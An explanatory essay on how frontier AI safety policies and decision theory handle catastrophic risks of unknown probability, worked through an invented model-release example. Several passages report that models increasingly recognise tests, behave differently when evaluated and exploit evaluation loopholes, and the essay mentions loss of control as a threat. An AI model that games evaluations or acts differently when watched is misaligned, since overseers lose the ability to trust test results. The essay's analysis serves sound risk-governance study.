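# How frontier safety policies handle risks whose probability cannot be estimated

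## Risk, deep uncertainty and the parts of a frontier safety policy

A frontier safety policy is a company's published set of rules for testing, safeguarding, releasing or withholding its most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. The policies cover a few severe dangers: a model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or it might escape its developer's control. An insurer can estimate the probability of a fire from records of past fires, but there are no such records for these catastrophes. The people who write and apply the policies must therefore decide how to handle dangers whose probability they cannot estimate from past events.

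METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the idea of a frontier safety policy to 2023, when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed it and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promises are voluntary. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had none, according to METR's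 *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies also change fast. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's went from version 1.0 to version 3.4 in about three years.

### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urns

In engineering and insurance, risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss, so a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $1,000 a year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses the same two factors for AI in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

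Calculating an expected loss requires both the probability of a harm and its severity. Suppose a harm would kill a million people, and experts can say only that its yearly probability is between one in a million and one in a hundred. The expected loss is then between 1 and 10,000 deaths a year, a range too wide to help much in deciding how much to spend on prevention.

The classic distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances, either by calculation (dice) or from past statistics (fires). He used "uncertainty" for everything else. Insurers can cover risks because, although any one house may burn, ten thousand houses burn at a fairly steady rate, and pooling them removes most of the doubt. Under uncertainty there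 is no such group to pool, usually because the situation is too unlike any other.

Knight conceded that when a person faces a single case on its own merits, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person forms an opinion, expresses it as a probability, and acts on it. Knight thought few cases were so isolated, except for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life. A decision that might end in global catastrophe closely resembles that exception. If Knight was right about how people act, his distinction matters least for the catastrophic risks to which people now apply it.

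Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gives a reason to think that Knight was wrong about how people act. It describes two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The proportion in Urn I is unknown, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each colour. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn at random pays $100. Within either urn, people typically do not care which colour they bet on. Given a choice of urn, most prefer Urn II for a bet on red, and most also prefer it for a bet on black.

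No probability fits both preferences. Let *p* be the chance of drawing red from Urn I. Someone who prefers Urn II for red must think *p* is less than 1/2, but someone who prefers Urn II for black must think 1 − *p* is less than 1/2, which makes *p* greater than 1/2. A person with both preferences is responding to something other than likelihood. Ellsberg called it ambiguity, a quality of the information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and unanimity. Ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the sources conflict. Ellsberg concluded that when ambiguity is high, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their own best estimates.

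His evidence was informal, mostly answers to hypothetical questions, although he could cite a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman with similar results. It also concerned how people choose rather than whether they choose well, and he had serious opponents on the second question.

### The Bayesian reply

Those opponents hold that nothing falls into Knight's second category. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s proposed inferring a person's probabilities from the bets they would accept. In Ramsey's example, a belief of degree 1/3 corresponds to a bet at 2 to 1. Savage then listed postulates that orderly preferences should satisfy. The most important is the sure-thing principle: if two gambles pay the same amount when some event occurs, the size of that shared payment should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone who obeys all the postulates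 chooses as if they held a probability for every event, whether or not there are statistics on it. On this view, people can have a probability that next year's models will contribute to a pandemic, just as they can have one for an election result.

Such a number would be a degree of belief rather than a frequency based on counted cases. A safety team that puts a danger at 1 in 1,000 is stating the odds at which it would bet. Another careful team might say 1 in 10, and no record exists that would show which team is wrong.

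Still, a Bayesian can reasonably reply that releasing a model is already a bet. Suppose a company goes by expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability). If it releases a model whose benefits it values at *B*, knowing that a catastrophe would cause a loss of *L*, it is acting as though the probability of catastrophe were below roughly *B*/*L*. The company is making this bet even if it doesn't write the number down, but outsiders then have a harder time seeing the odds.

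That seems right, but it leaves out how well supported the number is. Savage admitted, in a passage that Ellsberg quotes, that people feel "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others, and that his theory could not express the difference. When Ellsberg tried the urns on him, Savage was also among those who preferred to violate his axioms. A 1% based on a long run of flights and a 1% based on a show of hands at a workshop support the same bet today but not the same plan for the future, because a little new evidence could change the second a lot and would barely change the first.

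### Levels of uncertainty

Two categories are too few for practical work. In *Defining uncertainty* (2003), Warren Walker and colleagues treated uncertainty as any departure from complete knowledge of a system and graded it by level. Analysts who do long-range planning for flood defences or climate policy now commonly use four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance, and split the fourth in two. The placement of the AI examples below is illustrative.

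| Level | What people know | An AI danger at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The near future will resemble the recent past, so nobody needs to measure the doubt | A chatbot goes on inventing some of its facts |
| 2 | Probabilities, from data or a trusted model | People in acute mental health crises rely on a chatbot |
| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | AI ends up helping cyberattackers more than defenders |
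| 4a | Many plausible futures, with the causal mechanism in doubt | A novice builds a biological weapon with a model's help |
| 4b | Only that something unforeseen could happen | A catastrophe of a kind that nobody has described |

Level 4 is deep uncertainty in the strict sense. Jan Kwakkel and colleagues define it in *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (2016) as a state in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, which outcomes matter, or what the prior probabilities are. Because the definition includes disagreement, it can also apply to Bayesians. Experts who each hold a firm probability are in deep uncertainty if their probabilities all differ.

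Even the danger at level 2 has been only partly measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites platform data in which about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of acute crises such as psychosis or mania. These data measure how common distress is among users, but the review found no clear evidence that chatbots cause it.

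Biological weapons belong higher on the scale. Analysts can describe the event and many of the steps that lead to it, but the same reviewers find it hard to assess how much material obstacles still hold people back. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it, falls somewhere between 4a and 4b because people can name the outcome, but evidence about the routes to it comes largely from theory and laboratory studies.

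### Why AI catastrophe resists estimation

A standard insurance model shows what is missing. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, write the total loss over a period *t* as

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of harmful events in the period and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use the formula, an analyst needs the rate at which events arrive and the distribution of losses when they do. Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with medicines. A regulator who worries that a new drug damages the liver already knows what liver damage looks like, how to detect it and what it costs. The open question is how often it happens at a given dose, and trials can answer that. For AI catastrophe there are no past events from which to fit either half of the formula, and the numbers in circulation are often expert estimates.

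A few past cases would be of limited help because the models keep changing. New abilities sometimes appear unpredictably, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. A failure rate measured on one model may be of little use for estimating its successor's.

Aviation safety mostly concerns accidents, but frontier safety policies must also deal with people who want a weapon and adapt to safeguards. When a model refuses a request, they rephrase it or break it into smaller steps that look harmless. Their chance of success therefore depends on what they have learned about the defences, so last year's success rate is a poor guide to this year's.

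The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A reassuring result could therefore mean either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that it recognised the test and behaved differently. Running more tests of the same kind will not show which explanation is correct.

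The last obstacle is that the list of dangers may be incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. They argue that this goes beyond Knight, who was concerned with how to assign probabilities to events that one could at least name. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) similarly separates uncertainty about what the effects will be from uncertainty about how likely they are. A Bayesian can set aside some probability for "something else", but choosing how much requires guessing how much they have failed to imagine.

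These obstacles affect some risks more than others. Biological misuse is already widely recognized as a risk, but its probability is hard to estimate because it depends on what adversaries do and there is a lack of past cases. For loss of control, it is unclear whether the test results can be trusted.

### The parts of a policy

Frontier safety policies avoid some of this by promising that the company will take a certain step if a model can do a certain thing. Nobody has to estimate in advance how likely the model is to have that capability.

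A frontier safety policy begins with a threat model, which is a plausible route from an AI system to a catastrophe. The most common ones in METR's comparison of policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls for a credible pathway to extreme harm, and adds that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely. A policy can therefore include a risk whose probability has not been estimated.

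The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards. One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies.

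Evaluations then measure how close a model is to a threshold. Some are sets of questions. Others measure uplift, which is how much using the model increases a person's ability to cause harm, for instance by comparing novices who have access to it with novices who do not. A test that misses some of a model's abilities would understate the danger, so seven of the twelve policies commit to drawing out its full abilities.

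The policies include two kinds of safeguards. All twelve include measures for the deployed model, such as limiting who may use it or training it to refuse dangerous requests. Eleven also cover the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's protections.

The last part of a policy is a procedure for deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. Nine policies set out conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. A company can base the decision on absolute risk, meaning the risk that its own systems pose, or on marginal risk, meaning what they add to the risk from other developers' systems. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an absolute standard may handicap a careful company while its rivals continue, and that a marginal one invites "risk creep", in which many small additions,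 each acceptable alone, accumulate.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits the probability of harm of a given severity. Aviation regulators set risk thresholds when they cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to what society cares about, but calls capability thresholds a workable compromise because developers can measure abilities more easily than probabilities. The Forum's members are the companies that must apply the thresholds, so they have an interest in choosing ones that are easy to apply. However, Carpenter and colleagues, who are outside the industry, identify the same problem with estimating probabilities.

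Under this compromise, two models can cross the same capability threshold but pose very different risks. For example, the same dangerous ability might appear in one model open to a thousand vetted scientists and in another that anyone can download. Capability thresholds also still depend on judgments about likelihood. When Anthropic set its threshold at "significantly help", it judged that lesser help did not yet call for the stronger protections. That judgment involves an unquantified estimate of probability and harm, made when the policy is drafted rather than when a model is released.

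The Seoul commitments permit either approach. Companies may define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or deployment contexts, so a signatory can comply without stating a probability. But the companies also promised to go ahead only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below the threshold, and a capability test cannot settle that. Once a model has reached a capability threshold and safeguards are in place, someone still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for checking such judgements before release. Researchers have proposed numerical risk thresholds to constrain them, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of which decision-making approaches can support trade-offs over deployment when uncertainty is high and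 many impacts are hard to quantify.

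## One release decision under competing decision rules

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without reliable probabilities, and the rules can disagree about the same case. In an invented example, a company has trained a new model, and its biologists suspect that the model could help someone make a weapon, but their tests were ambiguous. The company can release the model now, release it with strong safeguards, or hold it back. The payoffs in the table, also invented, represent the total value to everyone affected, including the victims of an attack, on a scale where holding the model back counts as 0.

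| Option | The model gives attackers no real help | The model gives attackers real help |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −900 |
| Release with strong safeguards | 80 | −40 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

If the model is harmless, the safeguards lose 20 points because they cost money and block some legitimate users. If the model is dangerous, the safeguards cut the loss from 900 points to 40.

### Expected value

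Let *p* be the probability that the model gives attackers real help. The expected value of each option is then:

- Release now: 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p* = 100 − 1,000*p*
- Release with strong safeguards: 80(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 80 − 120*p*
- Hold back: 0

Releasing now beats safeguards when 100 − 1,000*p* is greater than 80 − 120*p*. That means 880*p* is less than 20, so *p* must be below about 0.023. Safeguards beat holding back while 80 − 120*p* is above zero, or until *p* reaches about 0.67. Beyond that the company should hold back.

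The middle band is wide, so a company can often follow this rule with only a rough idea of *p*. Experts who disagree about whether *p* is 5% or 50% still agree on safeguards. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) recommends similar reasoning to regulators, called breakeven analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having even if nobody can narrow that range. The method fails when the estimates fall on both sides of a boundary. A team that puts *p* at 1 in 1,000 would release the model now (99 points, against about 80 with safeguards), while a team that puts it at 1 in 10 would insist on safeguards (68 points, against 0 for releasing now).

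An old suggestion is to treat every scenario as equally likely when the probabilities are unknown. With two scenarios, *p* is 1/2, safeguards are worth 20 points, and releasing now is worth −400. If a colleague splits "real help" into help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, there are four scenarios, *p* rises to 3/4, and safeguards are worth −10. The company should then hold back, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. This example bears out Sunstein's description of the equal-likelihood principle as essentially arbitrary.

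### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin needs no probabilities. The company compares the worst payoff of each option (−900, −40 and 0) and picks the option with the highest, which is holding the model back.

Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, not exact payoffs, so it is useful when people cannot agree on how to weigh deaths against money. Its drawback is that gains outside the worst case don't affect the choice, however large they are. If safeguards scored 80 million points in the good case and −1 in the bad one, a company that followed maximin would still hold back.

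Economists have objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that the probabilities are known, and maximin is meant for cases where they are not. He worries instead that maximin could leave a society with no money to prevent a disaster that is almost certain to happen. In his example, a society faces up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser but still serious hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. Each is expensive to eliminate, and under maximin the society spends its money on the catastrophes first.

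Minimax regret takes missed gains into account. An option's regret in a given scenario is the best payoff available in that scenario minus the option's own payoff. The best choice is to release the model now if it gives no real help, for a payoff of 100, and to hold it back if it does, for a payoff of 0.

| Option | Regret if no real help | Regret if real help | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
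| Release now | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Release with strong safeguards | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Hold back | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The smallest of the largest regrets is 40, so the company releases with safeguards.

That answer seems sensible, but under this rule, adding an option the company would never take can change its choice between two others. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, an emergency programme to protect the public against biological attack, which pays 70 if the model is dangerous and −200 if it is not. Its largest regret is 300, so the company rejects it. But it raises the best available payoff in the dangerous scenario from 0 to 70, which raises the regret of safeguards there to 110. Holding back still has a largest regret of 100, so the company now chooses to hold back, and anyone who controls the list of options can exploit this effect.

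### A range of probabilities

A team often knows something about likelihood, but not enough to give the single probability that expected value requires. Maximin ignores this partial knowledge. Suppose the invented company's experts agree only that *p* lies between 0.005 and 0.2.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a rule for such cases. The company works out the expected value of each option for every probability in the range, keeps the lowest figure for each, and picks the option with the highest of these. Here both kinds of release do worse as *p* rises, so their lowest values come at 0.2:

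- Release now: 100 − 1,000 × 0.2 = −100
- Release with strong safeguards: 80 − 120 × 0.2 = 56
- Hold back: 0

The company releases with safeguards. The rule is equivalent to expected value when the probability range is a single number, and to maximin when the range runs from 0 to 1.

Maxmin expected utility also accounts for the choices people make with Ellsberg's urns. Suppose a person thinks the chance of red from the unknown urn is anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. At worst, a $100 bet on red from that urn is worth $40, and so is a bet on black. Either bet on the half-and-half urn is worth $50, so the person prefers that urn for both colors, without contradiction. Gilboa and Schmeidler allowed this pattern by weakening one of the standard requirements, so that mixing two gambles with a third must preserve the person's preference between them only if the third is a sure payoff.

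The company's decision depended only on the top of the range. Estimates of "0.005 to 0.2" and "0.19 to 0.2" therefore lead to the same decision, although the first is far more optimistic. A single pessimistic expert can make the company hold back the release by raising the upper limit of *p* above 0.67.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs this rule with a stricter test, under which one option beats another only if it does at least as well for every probability in the range. Releasing with safeguards beats holding back on this test, since it is worth 79.4 points at one end of the range and 56 at the other. It does not beat releasing now, which is worth 95 points when *p* is 0.005. So the experts can rule out holding back without settling their disagreement, but they need another rule to choose between releasing now and releasing with safeguards.

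*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two separate reasons for being pessimistic. One is that sharp probabilities are unavailable, and the other is a belief that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. People do seem to give bad outcomes extra weight. Sunstein (2003) notes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that most would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble has the smaller expected loss.

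The two reasons for wanting safeguards can lead to different decisions. Suppose new research shows that *p* is exactly 0.01. Releasing now would then be worth 90 points, and safeguards would be worth 78.8. A company that wanted safeguards only because it did not know *p* should drop them, while one that gives extra weight to disasters might keep them.

### The precautionary principle

Governments that wanted to act on uncertain dangers wrote the precautionary principle into their agreements, rather than maximin or minimax regret. The principle comes in weak and strong forms.

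The best-known weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In the invented case, this rules out the argument that the company should skip safeguards because nobody has proved the model dangerous, but it does not determine which option the company should take.

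A stronger rule comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. Their statement holds that people should take precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. If the invented company had to prove its model safe, it could not release it, because its test results were ambiguous.

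Sunstein also reports four forms in between, which the lawyer Richard Stewart distinguished. The mildest is only that uncertainty should not prevent regulation. The second requires a margin of safety, with limits set below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires the best available technology unless the activity's supporters can show no appreciable risk. The fourth and strictest prohibits the activity unless they can show this. The invented company would release with strong safeguards under the third and would not release under the fourth.

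Some people do demand certainty before taking precautions, although critics have called the weak form empty on the grounds that no reasonable person would. Sunstein himself cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take steps with economic costs until it was certain that global warming was a problem. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel defends the weak form as a rule for choosing decision procedures rather than policies. Under this rule, people should avoid procedures that uncertainty can bring to a halt, such as one that permits no safeguards until someone has a reliable value for *p*.

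The philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a form with more content that was still reasonable. In a 2006 essay that Sunstein quotes at length, Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, it seems foolhardy to take the first. Gardiner's principle, which builds on John Rawls's defence of maximin, tells people to follow maximin when four conditions hold, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists them:

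1. Knowledge of the probabilities is unavailable, or at best very insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

In the invented case, the principle gives a more moderate answer than plain maximin. By releasing under safeguards instead of releasing now, the company gives up at most 20 points to avoid a loss of 900. If it cares little about those 20 points, all four conditions hold. By holding back instead of releasing under safeguards, it would give up 80 points to avoid a loss of 40. If society can bear a loss of 40, the third condition fails, and so does the case for maximin. If 40 points represents thousands of deaths, the condition may hold. The answer depends largely on which losses the company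 considers unacceptable, and that cannot be determined from the payoffs alone.

Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. Many rules recommend a precaution that prevents a catastrophe at little sacrifice, so their agreement gives no reason to prefer maximin when precautions require large sacrifices. The first of the two comparisons supports Steel's objection, because minimax regret and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also reject releasing now. In the second, harder comparison, maximin and minimax regret recommend different options. Steel points out that writers have based the precautionary principle on each of these two rules, and that it cannot be identical to both.

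### When holding back is also a risk

The most influential objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle came from Sunstein, who argued in 2003 that it gives no guidance because regulation and inaction both carry risks, so it forbids both. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water may make local water systems so expensive that people drill private wells, where the water can be worse. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give advice only because people look at one danger and forget the rest.

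The objection applies to the zeros in the bottom row of the invented case, which are correct only if nothing bad happens when the company holds back. Suppose instead that its customers would move to a rival's model, which has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. Holding back might then have a payoff of 0 if the ability gives attackers no real help and −100 if it does. The worst payoffs become −900, −40 and −100, so a company that follows maximin now releases with safeguards. Under expected value, releasing with safeguards is better than holding back at every *p*. These results follow from changing one assumption about what other people would do, while keeping the company's values and rule the same.

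Defenders reply that Sunstein attacked a version of the principle that few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument works only if every risk, however small, triggers the principle and if the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most formulations mention serious harm. The encyclopedia also cites historical case studies, collected by Poul Harremoës and others, in which these risks were far from equal. But the collection consists of cases where governments reacted too slowly to real dangers such as asbestos, so it cannot show how often precautions turned out to be unnecessary.

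Steel gives a better answer by developing the idea that a precaution should be proportionate to the threat. Each version of the precautionary principle states how bad a harm must be, how much evidence for it is needed, and what precaution follows. Steel also requires consistency, which means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. His second requirement, efficiency, is that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass.

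Suppose that under this version of the rule, the invented company avoids any step if there is credible evidence that the step could lose it more than 50 points. Releasing now fails, because it could lose 900. With the original zeros, safeguards and holding back both pass, and the company chooses safeguards because they are more efficient, losing 20 points in the harmless case instead of 100. If holding back could lose 100 points because of the rival, it fails too, so the company still chooses safeguards.

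If safeguards could also lead to a loss of 60 points, all three options would fail, and the company would need a different version of the rule, perhaps with the limit at 80. So Steel's reply defeats the claim that precaution must lead to paralysis, but someone still has to choose the limit and decide which harms have credible evidence. A company could argue that the danger of holding back is credible if it wants to release, or speculative if it wants to look careful.

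By 2024 Sunstein had moved some way towards the defenders. He now considers strong protective measures reasonable against genuine catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He also warns that eliminating the worst case for AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains. He advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. In the original table, moving from immediate release to safeguards gives up 20 points in one scenario and saves 860 in the other. Moving from safeguards to holding back gives up 80 and saves 40. This favours safeguards unless *p* is very small or rather large, so people can reach that conclusion without agreeing on an exact value for *p*.

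### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The decision becomes harder if one possible outcome is enormously bad. Suppose an employee of the invented company points out a one-in-a-billion chance that releasing the model, even with safeguards, leads to human extinction, and values extinction at minus one trillion points. The expected loss is 1,000 points, far more than the 80 points the company hoped to gain, so under the expected-value rule it should hold the model back.

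A colleague then suggests that the model might help prevent a future extinction, so holding it back also carries a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion points. The two arguments cancel out. But if the first probability were 1.1 in a billion, the difference would be worth 100 points, which again outweighs every ordinary benefit of release. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities to within 10%, partly because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is much larger than the probability being estimated. The result therefore depends on whose speculation the company used, even though the calculation looks precise.

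Some small probabilities of large harms deserve attention. Sunstein thinks it is worth spending a lot of money to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths. He objects to huge spending on a one-in-a-billion chance of a harm that falls short of a true catastrophe. His objection does not cover harms that would be true catastrophes, which are the ones that matter here.

Maximin does not avoid this problem, because a company that follows it must respond to any possibility of extinction, however remote. This is why Gardiner's conditions require the possibility to be realistic, and according to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, all scholars who work on the precautionary principle seem to agree on that requirement. It is less clear what makes a possibility realistic when nobody has a probability for it. Sunstein observes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made some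 judgment of how likely it is.

The company could use a seemingly simpler rule and ignore any danger with a probability below a fixed cutoff of, say, one in 100,000. Its decision would then depend on how people describe the dangers. If an attacker could use the model in a thousand ways, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, every one falls below the cutoff, although together they amount to about one in 1,000. Cutoffs also don't prevent the paralysis that Sunstein described because, as Steel notes, the harms of a precaution may be likely enough to pass the cutoff too.

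Another approach is to consider the reasons for taking a threat seriously instead of its probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Resnik's proposal that a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or an analogy with a known process. Frontier safety policies similarly require a threat model with a credible pathway to harm. A biological attack by a novice with a model's help easily passes this test, since analysts can describe most of the steps. The employee's extinction story would not pass until someone could explain how the extinction would happen. A drawback is that this test excludes kinds of catastrophe that nobody has yet described.

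### Robust decision making

In practice, people would also argue about the table itself, including the 900, the 40 and whether there are only two scenarios. *Shaping the next one hundred years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) presented a method for situations where nearly everything in the model is open to dispute. The method grew out of work in the early 1990s at RAND, an American research institute. Lempert and Popper recall that they were struggling separately with climate change and with eastern Europe's move to market economies, while their colleague Steve Bankes studied how to use imperfect computer models to inform policy.

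In robust decision making, people propose a strategy and a computer tries to break it. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The analysts list the strategies under consideration and the uncertain assumptions, with a plausible range for each assumption.
2. A computer calculates how each strategy performs under a very large number of combinations of assumptions, without treating any combination as the best estimate.
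3. The analysts look for what the failures have in common. Lempert (2015) calls this scenario discovery.
4. People revise the strategy to deal with those failures, and the computer tests it again.

The aim of robust decision making is to find a strategy that performs acceptably across many futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) argues that relying on prediction can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, when the world changes fast.

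A small version of the test can be done by hand. In the original table, safeguards reduce the loss from 900 to 40, so about 4% of the harm gets past them. This fraction, *f*, is as uncertain as *p*, so let both vary, with *p* between 0.005 and 0.2 as before. Safeguards are then worth 80(1 − *p*) − 900*fp*. When *p* is 0.2, this is 64 − 180*f*, which is negative once *f* exceeds about 0.36. So across the whole range of *p*, safeguards are better than holding back as long as they stop at least about two thirds of the harm. They are worse when the model is fairly likely to be dangerous and the safeguards also let much of the harm through.

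That is more useful to the company than more argument about *p*. The company may never learn how many people will attempt an attack, but it can pay experts to try to get past its safeguards. If they succeed far too often, the plan has failed for a reason that engineers can work on.

The method does not produce a decision by itself. Lempert wants the computer to support discussion among people, not to dictate conclusions. If a strategy succeeds in 90% of the simulated futures, that figure depends entirely on which futures the analysts chose to simulate, but people may misread it as a 90% chance of success. The simulations also cannot cover a danger that is missing from the model.

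### Plans with signposts and triggers

The company's table also treats the decision as final, although the company could start carefully and change course as it learns more. For harms that are irreversible and poorly understood, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends paying for an "option" to prevent them later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later.

Suppose the invented company can delay release for a study that will show for certain whether the model gives attackers real help. The delay and the study reduce the payoff by 10 points. If the model is harmless, the company releases it and ends up with 90. If the model is harmful, the company holds it back and ends up with −10. The expected value is 90 − 100*p*, which is higher than that of safeguards at every *p* and higher than that of immediate release when *p* is above about 0.011. The largest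 regret is only 10. When *p* lies between 0.005 and 0.2, the lowest expected value is 70, compared with 56 for safeguards. The company would choose the study under almost every rule. The exception is maximin, because the study's worst outcome is −10 and holding the model back without a study gives 0. Under maximin, the company would hold the model back permanently without finding out whether it needed to.

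Flood planners have turned this idea into a method. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a planner who sets out a long-term vision, commits to short-term actions, and establishes a framework to guide later ones. The method combines two older approaches. In adaptive policymaking, planners act to reduce or hedge against the ways a plan could fail, and monitor signposts to see whether the plan needs to change. Adaptation pathways map possible sequences of actions. Haasnoot and colleagues tested the combination on water management in the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands, where sea level, river flow, the economy and politics could all change over the coming century.

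A trigger is the signpost value at which planners take the next step. Suppose a dike protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, a higher dike takes 20 years to build, and the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year. Construction must start when the rise reaches 30 centimetres. If the sea rises more slowly, the town builds later and saves money. The planners don't have to know the probability of a 50-centimetre rise by any particular year, but they need a good gauge and an upper bound on how fast the sea can rise.

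Adaptive plans can loosen as well as tighten. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive. Adaptive pathways also work well with robust decision making, since a stress test can show which assumptions would ruin a plan, and those assumptions are good candidates for signposts.

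### Capability thresholds as triggers

A capability threshold works in much the same way. Suppose the invented company chooses to release its model with safeguards and wants a policy for its successors. It could build one in the same steps as a flood planner:

1. It states what it wants to prevent, such as a biological attack that its model made possible.
2. It commits to a near-term action: release with the present safeguards.
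3. It picks a signpost, for instance how much a model improves the performance of novices on laboratory tasks.
4. It sets a trigger, the level of improvement at which the present safeguards would no longer be enough.
5. It writes down what it will do when a model reaches that level, such as stronger safeguards or a halt to deployment.

With a capability threshold, the company does not need to forecast when a model will reach the trigger, and it does not pay for the strongest safeguards while its models are too weak to need them. These are real advantages for a danger at the fourth level of uncertainty, and they explain much of the approach's appeal.

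The resemblance weakens at the fourth step. An engineer can calculate how much sea-level rise a dike will withstand, but no comparable model connects novices' scores in a laboratory test to the number of real attacks. In the invented case, the company would want to know whether a given score means that *p* is 0.01 or 0.1, because it should release now if *p* is 0.01 and add safeguards if *p* is 0.1. It cannot work that out from the score, so it has to set the trigger by judgment, as Anthropic did with "significantly help".

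The measurement is also less reliable. Suppose the 10-point study never raises a false alarm but misses half of all dangerous models, and the company still plans to release without safeguards after a reassuring result. If the model is dangerous, the company is equally likely to hold it back, which yields −10, or release it, which yields −910, for an average of −460. The expected value of the plan drops to 90 − 550*p*. The plan now beats both safeguards and immediate release only when *p* is between about 0.022 and 0.023, a range so narrow that the study is almost worthless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that some models can recognise a test and behave differently, so a company cannot assume that its own tests do much better.

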